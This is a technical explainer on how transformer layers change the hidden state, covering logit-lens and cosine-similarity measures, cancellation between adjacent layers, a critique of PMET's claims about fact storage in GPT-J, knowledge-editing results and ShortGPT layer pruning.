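Some late changes in the leading token are choices among candidates that reached the top ranks much earlier. On multiple-choice questions, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that the answer letters reached the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the leading letter kept changing after that. In Pythia 6.9B, the researchers copied states from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" into runs on questions with the answers A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the states were copied in early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they were copied in later layers.

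Attention can also cause late reversals. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave Llama-3.2-1B eight examples that were all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Under the logit lens, "dog" ranked above "cat" nearly 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11, but never by layer 14. With balanced labels, the figure also fell, but only to 49%, so the misleading labels explain only part of the drop. The early success is also hard to interpret because "dog" was the right answer to every test item, so the result would look the same if those layers ranked "dog" above "cat" whatever the prompt.

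Liu's causal evidence is stronger. Copying activations at five layers from runs with balanced labels into the misled runs recovered 89% of the lost probability of "dog". In Pythia-1B, copying attention outputs at three layers recovered 98%, while copying feed-forward outputs made little difference.

A late fall in a token's probability can also be what the user asked for. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a 28-layer model told not to use a particular word. When the model strongly favoured the word but obeyed, the instruction reduced the word's final probability from 0.93 to 0.22. Under the logit lens, the word's probability stayed near zero until the last six layers, with or without the instruction.

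## Reading the scores across all layers

Cosine scores usually start high, drop within a few layers, stay low through most of the network and rise again at the end. Much of this shape comes from the growing length of the hidden state, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a layer does very little. Other scores can show quite a different pattern across the same layers.

### Why later updates turn the state less

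Suppose that every layer adds an update of length 1, perpendicular to everything already in the state. The squared lengths then add up, so the state has length $\sqrt{l}$ after $l$ updates. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the same result, on average, for independent random updates. The next update is as long as all the others, but it turns the state less and less:

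| Updates so far | Length of state | Relative length of next update | Cosine score of next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.106 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.030 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.008 |

The score falls by a factor of almost 40, although every layer adds the same amount.

If the updates all point the same way, the state grows even faster, in proportion to depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that addition lengthens the state unless the updates systematically point against it. By the length formula given earlier, an update shortens the state only if the cosine between the two is below $-r/2$, where $r$ is the update's length divided by the state's. For an update one fifth as long as the state, the cosine must be below −0.1.

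Later layers could compensate by adding longer updates. If each update were perpendicular to the state and 0.3 times as long, the cosine score would be the same at every depth. The state would then grow by 4.4% per layer, or about fourfold over 32 layers. Csordás and colleagues explain why this may not happen. Before training, sublayers at all depths produce updates of the same expected length, because each receives a normalised input. Training can enlarge the weights of later layers, but weight decay counteracts this growth.

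Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state before every attention and feed-forward sublayer, at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The cosine between successive states rose with depth, so the state changed direction less in later layers. The absolute length of the updates also rose, most steeply in the last third of the network. The late layers therefore look least active when plotted by cosine score and most active when plotted by update length.

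### How similar should the states be?

Accumulation also makes states from distant layers similar. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) measures this by comparing every pair of layers using CKA, the similarity measure that ignores rotations. Its "effective depth" equals one divided by the mean similarity over all pairs, including each layer paired with itself. It is 1 if all the states are equivalent and $L$, the number of layers, if they are all unrelated.

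Even a model in which every layer adds something new scores low. If the updates are uncorrelated and vary equally across inputs, the similarity between the states after layers $l$ and $m$ (with $l$ the earlier) is $l/m$, and the effective depth is

$$\frac{2L}{L+1}$$

This is always below 2, and for 32 layers it is 1.94, so an effective depth of less than 2 doesn't mean that two layers would be enough for the model.

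Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen models on 10,000 passages of web text, and fifteen scored 20 to 44% below this reference value. Accounting for differences in update length did not remove the gap, but accounting for correlations between updates did. They also measured models with random weights. OLMo 2 7B had an effective depth of about 1.2 both before and after training, while Llama 3.1 8B had about 1.1 with random weights and 1.5 after training. An untrained model can thus have states as similar as a trained model's, so similarity alone is poor evidence that layers are redundant.

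### The change halfway through Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues looked for differences between early and late layers that accumulation alone would not reveal. Their main analyses used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten random examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They repeated many of these analyses on Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and on Qwen 3 8B, 14B and 32B.

The first measure is the length of each update relative to the length of the state it was added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network and dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rose again in the last few layers. The growth of the state could explain a gradual decline, but not such a sudden drop.

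They then measured the state-to-update cosine. They took a negative value to mean that the layer erases features already in the state, a positive value that it strengthens them, and a value near zero that it adds new ones. The cosine was near zero in the first layer and mostly positive in the next few. It was largely negative through the rest of the first half, then turned positive around the middle, where the relative length dropped. The state-to-state cosine hardly showed this change, because it was high between all neighbouring layers and often close to 1.

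Csordás and colleagues give two caveats about reading the cosine this way. First, models probably store more features than the state has dimensions, so the features can't all be perpendicular. Adding a new feature may then give a positive or negative cosine just because its direction overlaps with existing ones. Second, the cosine doesn't reveal new features if the same update also erases or strengthens old ones. For example, suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are mutually perpendicular features of equal length, and a layer changes the state from $A + B$ to $C + B$. The update is $C - A$ and the cosine is −0.5, which looks like erasure, although half of the update's squared length comes from the new feature.

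Csordás and colleagues also used the logit lens to compare each layer's projected distribution with the final output. Near the middle of the network, at about the depth where the cosine changed sign, the KL divergence began to fall and the overlap between the top five tokens began to rise steeply. They concluded that the second half of the network mostly refines the next-token probabilities.

### What skipping a layer changes

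Csordás and colleagues tested this interpretation by skipping layers. To skip layer $s$, they passed the state before it directly to layer $s+1$. They then measured how much the update of each later layer $l$ changed:

$$\frac{\|u_l - \bar{u}_l\|}{\|u_l\|}$$

Here $u_l$ is the update in the normal run and $\bar{u}_l$ is the update when layer $s$ is skipped. They took the maximum over tokens and prompts instead of the mean, in case a late layer matters only occasionally.

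Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later updates a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer. So the late layers seem to affect the current prediction mostly independently of one another. This agrees with the plots but is not entirely separate evidence, because a late update is short relative to the state, and leaving it out barely changes the direction of the next layer's input.

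A second version of the experiment skipped a layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Layers in the second half of the model now had almost no effect on the computation at those later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. They also had much less effect on the later predictions than layers in the first half. For "The capital of France is", this would mean that a late layer at "is" helps to choose "Paris" but adds little that the model uses later in the text.

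Part of this difference comes from the architecture. An update at one position can reach later positions only through attention in higher layers, so updates in late layers have fewer chances to do so. But layer 45 of an 80-layer model still has 35 layers above it, so having fewer chances is unlikely to explain such a marked decline around the middle.

Another intervention gave a similar result. Csordás and colleagues replaced a single token's state with an average state, one layer at a time. In an arithmetic example, this affected the answer in the first half of the network but had little effect in the second half. By then, the information from the earlier tokens had apparently reached the positions where the model used it.

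Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its late layers had larger relative updates than its early ones, and its early layers seemed to build little on each other's results from earlier tokens. The model started to combine information from those tokens only around layer 40. As in the other models, though, its late layers had little effect on later predictions.

### Different scores change at different depths

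In Llama 3.1 70B, the scores all seem to change at about the same depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tested this in the Qwen2.5 family by setting a threshold for each score: the state-to-update cosine turns from negative to positive, the KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and the top-5 overlap with the final output first exceeds 0.3. The table shows how far through the network each score crossed its threshold on GSM8K.

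| Model | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence halves | Top-5 overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73% | 91% | 94% |

In the 14-billion-parameter model, the cosine turns positive at layer 30, but the KL divergence doesn't halve until layer 40, and the top-5 overlap doesn't pass its threshold until layer 45. So for at least ten layers, the updates strengthen directions already in the state while the lens's prediction is still far from the final one. If those layers are refining a prediction, the logit lens can't decode it yet.

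A threshold alone can also be misleading. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the KL divergence fell below half its maximum at layer 20 on one dataset, layer 24 on another and layer 1 on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, so it's better to look at the whole curve.

Plotting the scores against relative depth helps when comparing models with different numbers of layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The predictions were generally best between layers at the same relative depth. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers, although the study tested only one pair of models.

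### How general is the pattern?

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements of relative length and state-to-update cosine on GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their prompts were short stories about family relationships that ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". In most of the models, relative length declined in later layers, and the updates were nearly perpendicular to the state in the middle layers and then became more aligned with it. The main exception was Phi-1, where the trend in the cosine seemed reversed.

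The logit-lens results were less uniform. In all the models, words for family relations became highly probable around two thirds of the way through, though the depth differed between model families. In almost all of them, the total probability of these words then fell in the last layers. The most extreme case was Phi-4-Reasoning on the longest stories, where the correct answer ranked first up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but only 10% at the end. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because they did not use the prompt format the model was trained on. Even so, a logit-lens curve may not rise steadily towards the final answer.

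Training can also change the depth at which answers become readable. When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on this task, family relations became readable at much earlier layers. When they instead used LoRA to train small additions to the attention weights, the depth hardly changed.

The studies disagree about whether models use more layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this on maths problems of increasing difficulty or on questions that need several facts, and Hu and colleagues reached the same conclusion on three datasets. Curth and colleagues used stories about families, varied the number of relationships the model had to combine from two to ten, and looked only at the position where the model gives its one-token answer. In several larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the correct answer began to rise several layers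 earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Curth and colleagues suggest that the earlier measurements missed this because they averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty more loosely. Relative length and cosine gave mixed results on the family stories too, so these scores may be less sensitive to difficulty.

Model families also differ in how similar the states of distant layers are. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, computed the cosine between the states entering every pair of layers, using 128 long passages of web text. They report a logarithmic score, which converts to these mean cosines:

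| Model | Layers | Mean cosine over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.45 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 40 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 0.64 |

In Llama, OLMo and Mistral, high similarity was mostly limited to nearby layers, while in Qwen3 it extended over much of the network. A plot that compares only adjacent layers could miss this difference. If eight layers each turn the state by 10° in the same direction, the total turn is 80°. If every second layer instead undoes the previous layer's turn, the total is zero, but the adjacent cosines are the same. Yun and colleagues also warn that layers with similar states need not have the same function.

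Some apparent differences between families come from a single token. Gahtan and colleagues averaged the states over each passage before comparing layers, so one very long state could dominate the average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the marker at the start of the text has such a state. Effective depth was 24% below the reference value when they included the marker and 41% below when they used only the token after it. Gemma 3 12B was the only model above the reference value, by about 17%, but its effective depth fell well below that value when they rescaled every token's state to the same length. Yun and colleagues compute a separate cosine for each token before averaging, so a very long state affects their results less.

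### Neighbouring layers partly cancel

The sign of the cosine between the hidden state and a layer's update doesn't show which earlier layer's contribution the update opposes. Patrawala and colleagues compared the layers' updates with one another, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, updates from adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, so they partly cancelled. Updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed partly in the same direction. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this cancellation between adjacent layers.

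An average of −0.2 may seem small, so Patrawala and colleagues compared it with two null models, using −0.1 as their cutoff for cancellation:

- **Random directions:** by the baseline given earlier, −0.1 is about six standard deviations below zero.
- **Updates from different tokens:** pairing one layer's update at one token with the next layer's update at another preserves the directions that each layer favours. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean was −0.004 and the standard deviation 0.033, so the cutoff is about three standard deviations below the mean.

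The second test is more realistic, but both treat the two updates as independent. In a real model they aren't, because the second layer receives a state that contains the first layer's update.

The cancellation develops during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through training. By 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, it had appeared in the middle layers, and it then grew stronger and spread to more layers.

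In the causal test already described, doubling one layer's update increased the opposition. Patrawala and colleagues also found that reducing the update weakened the opposition roughly in proportion. When they removed it entirely, the next layer's update often pointed partly in the direction of the missing one. But this doesn't show that the next layer selectively corrects mistaken features, because a layer that weakened everything in its input would also respond more strongly to a larger update.

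*Closed Gates Leak* (2026) supports this simpler explanation. With five unusually large coordinates of the state and each layer's average update excluded, the remaining cancellation came almost entirely from damping, in which the next layer reduces whatever points in certain directions. The next layer also damped random directions. In the six models with the most cancellation, it damped an update borrowed from another token 0.95 to 1.01 times as much as the token's own. The result for random directions held in five of those six models when the large coordinates and averages were included, as in Patrawala and colleagues' study. This makes it less likely that the cancellation is mainly one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones.

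The amount of cancellation also depends on the text. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted an average of 12.4 cancelling pairs of layers at a line break and 7.6 at the word "sustainability". On long Wikipedia articles, every 1,000 tokens of context added about one pair. Short prompts may therefore show less cancellation than long documents.

### Comparing states several layers apart

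The next layer may undo part of an update, so a change across one layer may not last. Suppose one layer replaces 20 of the top 50 tokens and the next brings the same 20 back. The Jaccard similarity is 0.43 across each layer, which suggests two large changes, but 1 across both layers together. Also comparing each state with the states two, four and eight layers later can help show which changes last.

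For hidden states, we can compare the net change over $k$ layers with the individual updates:

$$\frac{\|h_{l+k} - h_l\|^2}{\|u_l\|^2 + \dots + \|u_{l+k-1}\|^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if the updates are all perpendicular to one another, below 1 if they cancel on balance, and above 1 if they reinforce one another. For updates of equal length, with a cosine of −0.2 between neighbours and 0 between all other pairs, the ratio is 0.80 over two layers and 0.65 over eight. The net change is therefore 11% shorter over two layers (√0.80 ≈ 0.89) and 19% shorter over eight (√0.65 ≈ 0.81) than it would be without cancellation. On average, most of the change remains, but the updates can cancel almost completely in particular directions.

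Comparing states further apart, however, can miss temporary changes that matter. If layer 10 adds information and layer 11 removes it, the states before layer 10 and after layer 11 may be identical. But layer 11 still received the information, and its attention sublayer could have copied it to a later token.

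## A worked case: factual recall in GPT-J

In *PMET*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) used cosine and Jaccard similarity to argue about where GPT-J stores facts. PMET is a model-editing method, which replaces a learned fact by altering some of the model's weights. Earlier methods changed only feed-forward weights. The researchers asked whether an edit should also change attention weights, and concluded from the similarity scores that it need not.

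### The comparison and its results

The experiment used GPT-J and 1,209 factual statements from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Each prompt leaves the answer for the model to supply, as in "The Space Needle is located in the city of". The analysis covered only the last token of each prompt, where attention can gather information from the whole statement.

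At each of the 28 layers, they compared the state entering the layer, $h$, with the attention sublayer's output, $a$, and separately with the feed-forward sublayer's output, $m$. For each pair they calculated the cosine similarity of the vectors and the Jaccard similarity of their top 50 tokens, then averaged both measures over the statements.

In the first 15 layers, the scores for both sublayers varied a lot from layer to layer. After that, the feed-forward scores changed more slowly and settled, while the attention scores kept varying to the end of the network.

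In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed the procedure of Meng and colleagues and kept only prompts that a model completes correctly, which left 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 but 1,199 for GPT-J. The GPT-J curves may therefore come from prompts selected for GPT-2. If so, GPT-J probably got some of the answers wrong, and the averages mix successful recall with failures.

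### What a low score means here

By their equations, Li and colleagues measure the state-to-update cosine, because the "after" vector is defined as the update alone, $a$ or $m$. Their text describes the two vectors as hidden states "before and after" a sublayer, which suggests $h$ and $h + a$. The equations are the best guide to what they measured, since neither the paper's appendices nor the readme released with their code clarifies the definition.

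This choice suits GPT-J's parallel layout, in which $h$ is the real input to both sublayers.

A low cosine therefore means the sublayer's update points in a quite different direction from the existing state. It doesn't show how much the state changed, because cosine ignores the update's length.

The same is true of the Jaccard similarity. Even when an update's top 50 tokens have nothing in common with the state's, adding an update with a small norm may leave the state's top 50 unchanged. Low overlap may also mean only that the update's list is noise, since whole updates are often hard to read as tokens. Li and colleagues don't specify whether they applied the final normalisation before the unembedding, and this can change which tokens make the list.

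### From similar vectors to unedited attention weights

Their argument runs as follows:

1. The more similar two hidden states are, the more consistent the knowledge they contain.
2. After layer 15, the feed-forward scores settle and the attention scores don't. So the knowledge in the feed-forward outputs becomes consistent, while the knowledge in the attention outputs keeps changing.
3. This is because attention continually extracts various kinds of knowledge, while the feed-forward sublayers mainly extract their own.
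4. Attention weights therefore store general patterns for extracting knowledge, and adding a new fact doesn't require changing them.

Li and colleagues hypothesize that similarity and knowledge are linked. For support, they cite *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2019), which compares pairs of image-recognition networks. That paper defines a layer's knowledge as the set of visual concepts its features encode, and explicitly distinguishes this from the similarity of the features. In its toy example, a network shuffles the features in one layer and unshuffles them in the next, which changes the features but not the knowledge they encode. If the shuffle turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0), the cosine similarity between the two is 0.

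Liang and colleagues detect shared knowledge despite such differences by training a small network to reconstruct one network's features from the other's. Their work therefore supports testing for shared knowledge with reconstruction rather than cosine similarity. Shuffling matters less within a single residual stream, where all the vectors use the same coordinates, but a model can still represent related information in different directions. For example, Nadaf's function vectors often made a model give the right answer even though the vectors' own top tokens were incoherent.

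Inferring consistent knowledge from settled scores confuses a steady score with a high one. If similarity measures consistency, a score that stays at 0.1 means that the two vectors are consistently different. A steady cosine also doesn't show that the feed-forward updates are "stabilizing in a specific direction", as Li and colleagues put it, because two updates that each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same state can have any cosine with each other from −0.82 to 1. Testing whether the updates settle on one direction requires comparing them with one another, as Patrawala and colleagues later did in other models.

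Even if the knowledge in attention's output does keep changing, the opposite conclusion, that attention weights may need editing, is just as plausible. A sublayer that supplies a new fact should write something the state doesn't yet contain, so attention's output could differ from the state because attention weights supply facts. The scores can't distinguish facts stored in attention weights from information that attention moved from other tokens.

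The measurements don't support the claim that attention's patterns are general, because each score compares two vectors from the same prompt. To test generality, the researchers would have had to compare different prompts, for instance by checking whether the same attention heads perform the same operation for the Space Needle and the Colosseum.

The scores also do not match the edits. PMET edits GPT-J in layers 3 to 8, using the sublayers' outputs at the last token of the subject. In the Space Needle prompt, that token belongs to "Needle", while the scores describe the final "of". The two sublayers' scores start to differ only after layer 15, and both vary in the layers that PMET edits.

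### Other explanations of the curves

Part of the difference may come from the architecture. Unlike the feed-forward sublayer, attention draws on other tokens' states, and it can draw on different tokens at each layer. Its output could therefore keep differing from the current token's state, whatever its weights store.

A feed-forward score can also settle because the updates share a constant component. Suppose that every update is the sum of a fixed vector of length 0.5 and a new part of length 1 that is perpendicular to everything else. If the state is the sum of $l$ such updates, its cosine with the next one is

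$$\cos(h, m) = \sqrt{\frac{l}{5(l + 4)}}$$

This is 0.20 after one update, 0.32 after four, 0.40 after sixteen and 0.42 after twenty-seven. The fixed vector is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about the Space Needle or any other subject. The curve still rises quickly and then levels off, much as it would if the model had finished recalling a fact.

A third possibility is that late feed-forward sublayers strengthen an existing prediction. Csordás and colleagues interpreted the positive cosine similarities between the hidden state and its update in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B this way. If GPT-J behaves similarly, its feed-forward scores may settle because the sublayers have moved from recalling facts to refining the output.

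Two simple controls, neither of which Li and colleagues report, would help separate these explanations. Pairing each update with the state from a different prompt would show how much of the similarity is unrelated to the particular fact. Running the same test on prompts that require no factual knowledge would show whether the pattern is specific to recall.

No later study appears to have repeated this exact test. Researchers more often compare the states of adjacent layers. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026), for example, classifies a group of late layers as "idle" if adjacent states in the group have cosines above 0.95, on the grounds that such layers add little new information. An update that points exactly along the state would have a cosine of 1 in both tests, but it would count as a sign of consistent knowledge in the earlier study and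 of a redundant layer in the 2026 paper.

### What the editing experiments show

PMET builds on MEMIT, a method that can edit thousands of facts at once. MEMIT searches for a change to a layer's whole state that produces the new answer, then alters feed-forward weights to bring that change about. Li and colleagues object that the whole state also contains information from attention and from earlier layers, which the feed-forward weights shouldn't have to reproduce. PMET therefore works like this in GPT-J:

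1. At the subject's last token in layer 8, it searches for a change to the attention output, $\delta_a$, and a change to the feed-forward output, $\delta_m$, that together make the new answer likely. It also tries to keep the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the original ones.
2. It discards $\delta_a$ and takes $m + \delta_m$ as the output that the feed-forward sublayer should produce.
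3. It adjusts the second feed-forward matrix in layers 3 to 8 to bring about this output for the edited subjects, while disturbing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible.

The methods also differ in how they spread an edit over the layers. If $R$ is the difference between the desired and current outputs, MEMIT assigns $R/(9 - l)$ to layer $l$, while PMET assigns $R/\sqrt{9 - l}$. For layer 3, MEMIT therefore assigns 17% of the difference and PMET assigns 41%.

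The main test used CounterFact, a dataset of false statements for a model to adopt. The table shows success rates (in per cent) after 10,000 edits to GPT-J. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns.

| Method | Overall score | Edited statements | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
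| PMET | 86.2 | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 |
| PMET without $\delta_a$ | 85.0 | 98.9 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| PMET, also editing attention weights | 84.9 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 68.6 |
| PMET with MEMIT's spreading rule | 83.3 | 96.7 | 78.4 | 77.3 |

PMET also scored higher than MEMIT on GPT-NeoX-20B (84.3 against 82.0). On zsRE, a question-answering dataset, the two methods performed almost equally well in GPT-J, where PMET scored 90.6% on paraphrased questions and MEMIT scored 89.7%.

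The row on editing attention weights gives the best evidence against editing them. Doing so raised success on paraphrases by 0.7 points but reduced preservation of unrelated facts by 2.8 points. The trade-off was similar after 1,000 edits (0.7 points gained, 1.2 lost) and 5,623 edits (1.5 gained, 3.4 lost). This result doesn't depend on the similarity scores.

This result is about editing, though, and is little evidence of where GPT-J originally stored its facts. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights hold a small amount of factual knowledge. They also added the attention edits to the full feed-forward edits, so the damage to unrelated facts may be due to the larger total change. Editing attention alone, or dividing a fixed amount of change between the two sublayers, would be a fairer test.

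The benefit of searching for $\delta_a$ depends on the number of edits. Leaving it out lowered success on paraphrases by 3.8 points after 10,000 edits, but raised it by 0.5 points after both 1,000 and 5,623 edits.

The spreading rule mattered more than either choice about attention. With MEMIT's rule, PMET's overall score fell to 83.3, below MEMIT's 85.8. PMET's lead on this test therefore depends on its spreading rule, which is unrelated to what attention stores. Li and colleagues don't report MEMIT with PMET's rule, so we can't tell how much PMET's separate treatment of the sublayers contributes.

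They also warn that a successful edit doesn't necessarily mean the model has absorbed the fact. A model edited to name a new British prime minister, for example, might still get that person's background wrong.

### Do attention weights store facts?

Some of the evidence suggests that feed-forward sublayers recall facts. Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject in GPT-2 XL's input, restored one internal output at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the prompt's last token. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward sublayers recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

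In a 2023 study, Geva and colleagues found a larger role for attention. They projected each update at the prompt's last token onto the vocabulary and checked whether its top-ranked token was the model's answer. In GPT-2 XL, attention updates ranked the answer first in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward updates. When an attention update ranked the answer first, the answer's average rank in the subject's hidden state was about 1,000, so attention was selecting the answer, not just passing on the subject's top token.

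But attention can raise the probability of an answer that is stored elsewhere. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) examined GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B after successful edits and estimated how much each sublayer contributed to the log-probability of the new answer. The largest increases came from attention in the middle and late layers. This was true even for MEMIT and for Meng and colleagues' ROME, editing methods that change only feed-forward weights. The edits had written the new fact into feed-forward weights, yet attention sublayers did the most to raise its probability. A sublayer's contribution to the answer is therefore poor evidence that its weights contain the fact.

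Geva and colleagues also combined each attention head's weights with the token embeddings to get a table of which output tokens the head promotes for each input token. For cases where an attention update had ranked the answer first, they checked whether any head's table listed the answer among the top ten tokens for one of the subject's tokens. This was true in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these associations were spread over 150 heads, and some heads held hundreds of them.

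This is more direct evidence of storage than the similarity scores, and it comes from the same model Li and colleagues studied. They cite the paper for the idea that attention extracts facts, but the paper also concludes that attention weights encode facts. The method is approximate, because real heads receive processed states instead of plain embeddings. A head that promotes words loosely related to its input might pass the test for some subjects without storing the specific fact.

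The sublayers that factual recall depends on may differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) extended these experiments to 17 models. In most GPT and Llama models, recall depended mainly on early feed-forward sublayers. In Qwen models, restoring the output of early attention sublayers at the subject's last token also had a large effect.

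Their tests gave conflicting results, however. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they restored the state but kept the output of the most influential attention sublayer corrupted, which reduced the recovery by only 8%. Doing the same with a feed-forward sublayer reduced it by 84%. They then set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. By this measure, early attention again mattered a great deal in Qwen.

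Choe and colleagues trust the last test most, because information can bypass a single attention sublayer. They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention. But early attention also has to combine "Space" and "Needle" before any later sublayer can look up the landmark, so removing it would disrupt recall even if it stored no facts. Choe and colleagues also suggest that the difference between model families may be related to how the models split subjects into tokens.

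Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, recommend editing both attention and feed-forward weights, the opposite of PMET's advice. They divide each edit according to how much each kind of sublayer contributes in restoration tests. Attention weights get 30% of their calculated change in Qwen2.5-7B and 10% in Mistral-7B, and feed-forward weights get 70% and 90% of theirs. With 500 zsRE edits, their method succeeded more often than MEMIT in both Qwen (92.1% against 91.1%) and Mistral (86.2% against 83.6%). With 300 edits in Qwen, AlphaEdit, which changes only feed-forward weights, did better than their method (95.0% against 94.0%).

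These results suggest that attention weights can store an edited fact, at least in combination with feed-forward weights. They don't show that the original fact was stored there. The comparison didn't include PMET and used different models, so we can't tell from it whether PMET's advice is right for GPT-J.

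## Checking the scores by removing layers

Cosine scores and token rankings describe what a layer adds to the hidden state. To test whether the model depends on that addition, researchers run it without the layer and measure how much worse it performs. These tests produced both the main evidence for judging layers by cosine score and, later, the main evidence against it.

### How to remove a layer

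The simplest method is to skip the layer, as Csordás and colleagues did. This is the same as setting its updates $a_l$ and $m_l$ to zero. To remove one sublayer, we set only its update to zero. In a sequential layer, removing attention also changes the feed-forward sublayer's input, so the effects of removing each sublayer alone may not add up to the effect of removing the whole layer.

Researchers can also replace a layer's update instead of deleting it. Siddiqui, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *A deeper look at depth pruning of LLMs*, averaged each layer's update over a sample of text and added this average whenever they removed the layer. This keeps what the layer adds to every token and removes only what depends on the particular text. In Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, adding the average raised MMLU accuracy by about five percentage points at some stages of pruning, compared with skipping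 the same layers. Part of the damage from skipping a layer therefore comes from losing the constant part of its update. Another method, resampling, inserts the layer's update from an unrelated text.

The result also depends on what we measure afterwards:

| Measure | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the intact model's output | Any text | Whether the change was harmful |
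| Loss or perplexity | Text with its real next tokens | Failures on a particular kind of task |
| Task accuracy | Questions with known answers | Changes that leave the chosen answer the same |

Hinostroza and colleagues use task accuracy and correct it for guessing. If $A$ is the intact model's accuracy, $A_{-l}$ its accuracy without layer $l$, and $r$ the accuracy expected from guessing, the layer's relevance is

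$$1 - \frac{\max(A_{-l} - r,\ 0)}{A - r}$$

provided that $A$ is above $r$. Suppose a model answers 65% of four-option questions correctly, and 45% without the layer. It has lost half of its 40-point advantage over guessing, so the relevance is 0.5. The score is negative if the model does better without the layer.

Models can usually lose a single layer and still predict fairly well. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million tokens of text. They report that deleting a layer or swapping it with its neighbour preserved 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Removing the first layer, however, was catastrophic, and the models spread their predictions over many tokens. Belrose and colleagues had also found the first layer crucial,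 while removing any other barely raised perplexity.

### What ShortGPT removed

If most layers are dispensable, a score that identifies them and takes little compute would be useful for making models smaller. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) computed each layer's cosine score on a sample of books and deleted the lowest-scoring layers, without retraining. They removed about a quarter of the parameters from two Llama 2 models and two Baichuan 2 models. Across 13 tests, the smaller models kept 85 to 92% of the original models' average score.

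The average hides large differences between tests. These are some of the results for Llama 2:

| Test | 7B, intact | 7B, pruned | 13B, intact | 13B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text) | 71.6 | 74.7 | 82.4 | 62.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| XSum (summarising news) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |

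(The paper's introduction gives 52.2 instead of 54.7 for the pruned 13B model on MMLU.)

The pruned 7B model could still choose answers to exam questions but could no longer write a summary. The average also includes tests on which scores had little room to fall. On CMNLI, which has three possible answers, the intact and pruned 7B models both scored 33%, the same as guessing.

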